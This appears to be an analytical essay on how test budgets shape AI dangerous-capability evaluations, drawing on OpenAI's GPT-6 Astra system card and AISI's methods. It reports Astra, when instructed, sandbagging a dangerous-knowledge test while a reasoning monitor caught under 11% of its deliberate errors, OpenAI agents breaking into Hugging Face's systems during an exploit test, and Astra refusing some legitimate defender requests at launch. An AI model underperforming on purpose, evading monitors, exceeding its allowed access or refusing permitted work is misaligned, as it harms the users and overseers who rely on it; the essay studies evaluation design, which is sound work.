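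OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it judged GPT-6 Astra by the existing thresholds. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, based on a few days of internal results and on expert assessments. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later and described the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card reports spending differently from test to test:

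| Hacking test | Attempts or agents | Spending reported |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (known browser flaws) | 5 attempts per flaw, with credit for anything achieved in any of them | Full score even at the lowest effort tested |
| ExploitGym (known flaws in various software) | Not stated | Score as a function of output tokens, up to a cap |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without source code) | 1 and 4 attempts | Tokens added up over the 4 attempts |
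| Attack on a browser | Up to 64 subagents | 29 hours, then another 12 |
| Attack on an operating system | Up to 64 subagents | Within 12 hours |

Results on SRE-Bench show why reports should state the number of attempts. Astra scored 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with four, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 55.9% with one and 68.7% with four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have reached 96% with four attempts. It evidently kept failing the same tasks, so its score with one attempt was a better guide to its limits than that calculation would suggest.

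The last two tests in the table had the most generous limits. Astra worked at a very high effort setting with web access, and could divide the job among up to 64 subagents, which are parallel copies of itself. Experts supervised but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

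OpenAI reports how many hours these tests took, but not how many tokens or dollars they used or how many runs failed. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost about $10 an hour. At that rate, 41 hours of work on the browser would cost about $400 for one agent, or $26,000 if 64 subagents worked the whole time, a sum far fewer attackers could afford.

The budget doesn't seem to have been a criterion in the decision. In its September 1 post, OpenAI cited Astra's benchmark results, its more efficient use of tokens and the expert tests. A positive finding didn't require naming a budget, because one success is enough to show that a capability exists at some price. But the long time limits did affect the evidence, since the browser test would have counted as a failure if the experts had stopped at 24 hours. Astra failed to break the fully hardened targets in Irregular's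 tests, which may have been harder or had smaller budgets.

The budget matters more when OpenAI decides that a model is below a threshold. The company calls its test results a lower bound on the model's ability and says that longer runs, among other things, could reveal more, so the results can't show that the model is below the threshold.

Astra stayed below Critical in biology because it missed the target on all four tests OpenAI now uses for that level. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, and Astra scored 0.528 against a target of 0.600. The descriptions of these tests list the model's data and tools but no token budget. In AI self-improvement, Astra stayed below High. One of the tests gives the model one H100 chip and five hours to improve a small language model, which is half the time the original version of that benchmark allowed. In another,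 Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, which was below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Repeating these tests with twice the time would show whether the limits affected the results.

OpenAI already makes a correction of this kind for refusals. Astra scored 63% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%. Many of its failures were refusals, so OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as a success. The result was 90%, and OpenAI treated Astra as above the baseline. The equivalent for a test that ends because the budget runs out would be a high estimate of what the model could have done with a larger budget.

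### Testing at several budgets

AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It reports how far each model gets at each budget and how reliably, so readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, they kept the token limit from earlier tests, so the scores were comparable with earlier ones.

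AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which a test result is useful. It checks whether a model's reach, the number of tasks it can solve at all, has stopped rising. This standard is easier to meet than requiring the whole score to level off. Suppose a model can solve the same 30 tasks with 20 million tokens as with 50 million, but its success rate on them rises from 40% to 70%. By this standard, 20 million tokens is enough to find out which tasks the model can do, though a tester would underestimate how often it succeeds with 50 million.

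Larger budgets make each attempt more expensive, so AISI has looked for ways to make fewer attempts. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, from August 2026, describes a free program called optstop. As results come in, optstop calculates a range that probably contains the model's true success rate, for each task and for the whole group. It stops testing when the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned length. Optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the tester is looking for.

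In trials on public benchmarks, optstop cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. A plan of 200 tasks with ten attempts each would shrink from 2,000 attempts to between 60 and 860. AISI warns that the reduction may be smaller when the tester plans fewer attempts, as is common with long hacking tests.

A precise result can still be misleading if each attempt is too short. Every model that succeeded on The Last Ones used at least 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every attempt would have failed, and running more attempts would only have made the tester more confident that the success rate was near zero.

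### Four rules for choosing a budget

A framework could base its test budget on a typical user, a named attacker, the plateau of the curve or the highest plausible spending. These rules can give opposite results for the same model. Take AISI's two estimates of the best models' horizon on hacking tasks, 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A power law through them is

horizon in hours ≈ 2 · (x / 2.5 million)^0.65

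where x is the number of tokens per attempt. Suppose tokens cost $1 per million, which roughly fits AISI's costs in March, and a company's policy requires extra safeguards at a horizon of 8 hours. The budgets below are invented:

| Rule | Budget per attempt | Horizon | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | $2.50 | 2 hours | No |
| Named attacker: one person | $10 | 5 hours | No |
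| Named attacker: criminal group | $50 | 14 hours | Yes |
| Plateau | More than $50 | At least 14 hours | Yes |
| Highest plausible spending | $1,000 | About 98 hours | Yes |

The model crosses the threshold at about $21 per attempt. If the threshold were 40 hours instead, the first three rows would be "No". The plateau rule would be inconclusive, because the curve is still rising at $50 and nobody knows where it levels off. The last row would still be "Yes", but only if we extended a line through two points to 20 times the largest budget tested.

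Testing a model with a typical user's budget is reasonable for harms from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, but it is a poor way to test for misuse, because someone planning a serious attack will probably spend more than most customers do.

Naming an attacker works better for misuse, but the policy has to state the total budget as well as the budget per attempt. If a model succeeds 5% of the time at $10 per attempt, someone with $500 can try 50 times and has a 92% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences. If the company plans to release the model's weights, the policy should also account for future hardware costs, because the company can't withdraw them later. If those costs keep falling by about 30% a year, the same money will buy nearly three times as much computing in three years, and by the formula above the same model's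 horizon will double.

The plateau rule doesn't require guessing about attackers, and it works where curves flatten early, as Ruiloba Portilla found they do on benchmarks that mostly require a single answer. On some other tasks, Brown said, current models can keep improving for weeks with suitable software around them. At one extreme, he said, a person who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born won't remember it by thinking for a week without reference books. At the other, anyone can eventually solve a Sudoku puzzle by trying random numbers, so the chance of success keeps rising with time.

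A curve can also flatten because the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged without being told to, though these tests don't show that Astra does this.

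Testing with the highest plausible budget makes sense for attacks by governments. It also makes sense for the risk that a model will cause harm on its own while its developer is using or testing it, where the relevant budget is whatever the developer allows. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, while taking the ExploitGym test. Because the relevant budget depends on the risk, a single rule is unlikely to suit a whole framework. A company could test with the budgets of several named attackers when deciding about release, and with the largest budget it plans to give the model when deciding about internal use.

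### Cost, false alarms and convenient budgets

The most obvious objection to high-budget tests is their cost. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate on a task is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures in a row. That would cost $3,000 per task at $10 per attempt, roughly what AISI paid on average in its March experiments, and about $129,000 at $429 per attempt, the cost of a typical successful GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy. A leading AI company could afford this for a few important tasks, and running the attempts in parallel would keep the delay to a few days.

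Spending more can't shorten a single month-long attempt in the same way. OpenAI's framework combines quick tests, which keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deeper tests that check the quick tests' results. This is a sensible compromise, but newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a deep test of an old model may give false reassurance about a new one. A company could also keep testing after release and tighten its safeguards if a long run reveals something dangerous. That works for a closed model, but it is too late once a model's weights are public.

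A second objection is that large budgets will produce false alarms. With enough money, even a weak model might eventually produce a dangerous result by chance, just as random guessing would eventually solve a Sudoku, and unnecessary safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, and warned customers that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. At launch, Astra also refused some requests that would have helped defenders.

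Testers can reduce false alarms by comparing the model with what the same money would buy without it. If an intelligence agency's own staff could develop an exploit for $1 million, a model that produces the same exploit for $1 million adds little to the danger from that agency. It adds more to the danger from someone who can't hire experts at any price. OpenAI's criterion about existing tools already includes cost, so the company could apply the same reasoning to its thresholds. Safeguards could also depend on the cost per success. A capability that costs $100,000 per success might call for closer monitoring and preparation, while one that costs $100 might call for immediate restrictions.

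Finally, a developer could pick a budget that gives a convenient result. In the example with the 8-hour threshold, the model would fall just below the threshold with a limit of $20 per attempt and just above it with a limit of $25. Setting the budget before testing begins or letting an outside body such as AISI choose it would help. Publishing the whole curve would help more, because readers could see whether the score was still rising at the limit and apply a different budget themselves. OpenAI already plots Astra's ExploitGym results against output tokens, and it could do the same for the biology and self-improvement tests in which Astra fell short of a threshold.
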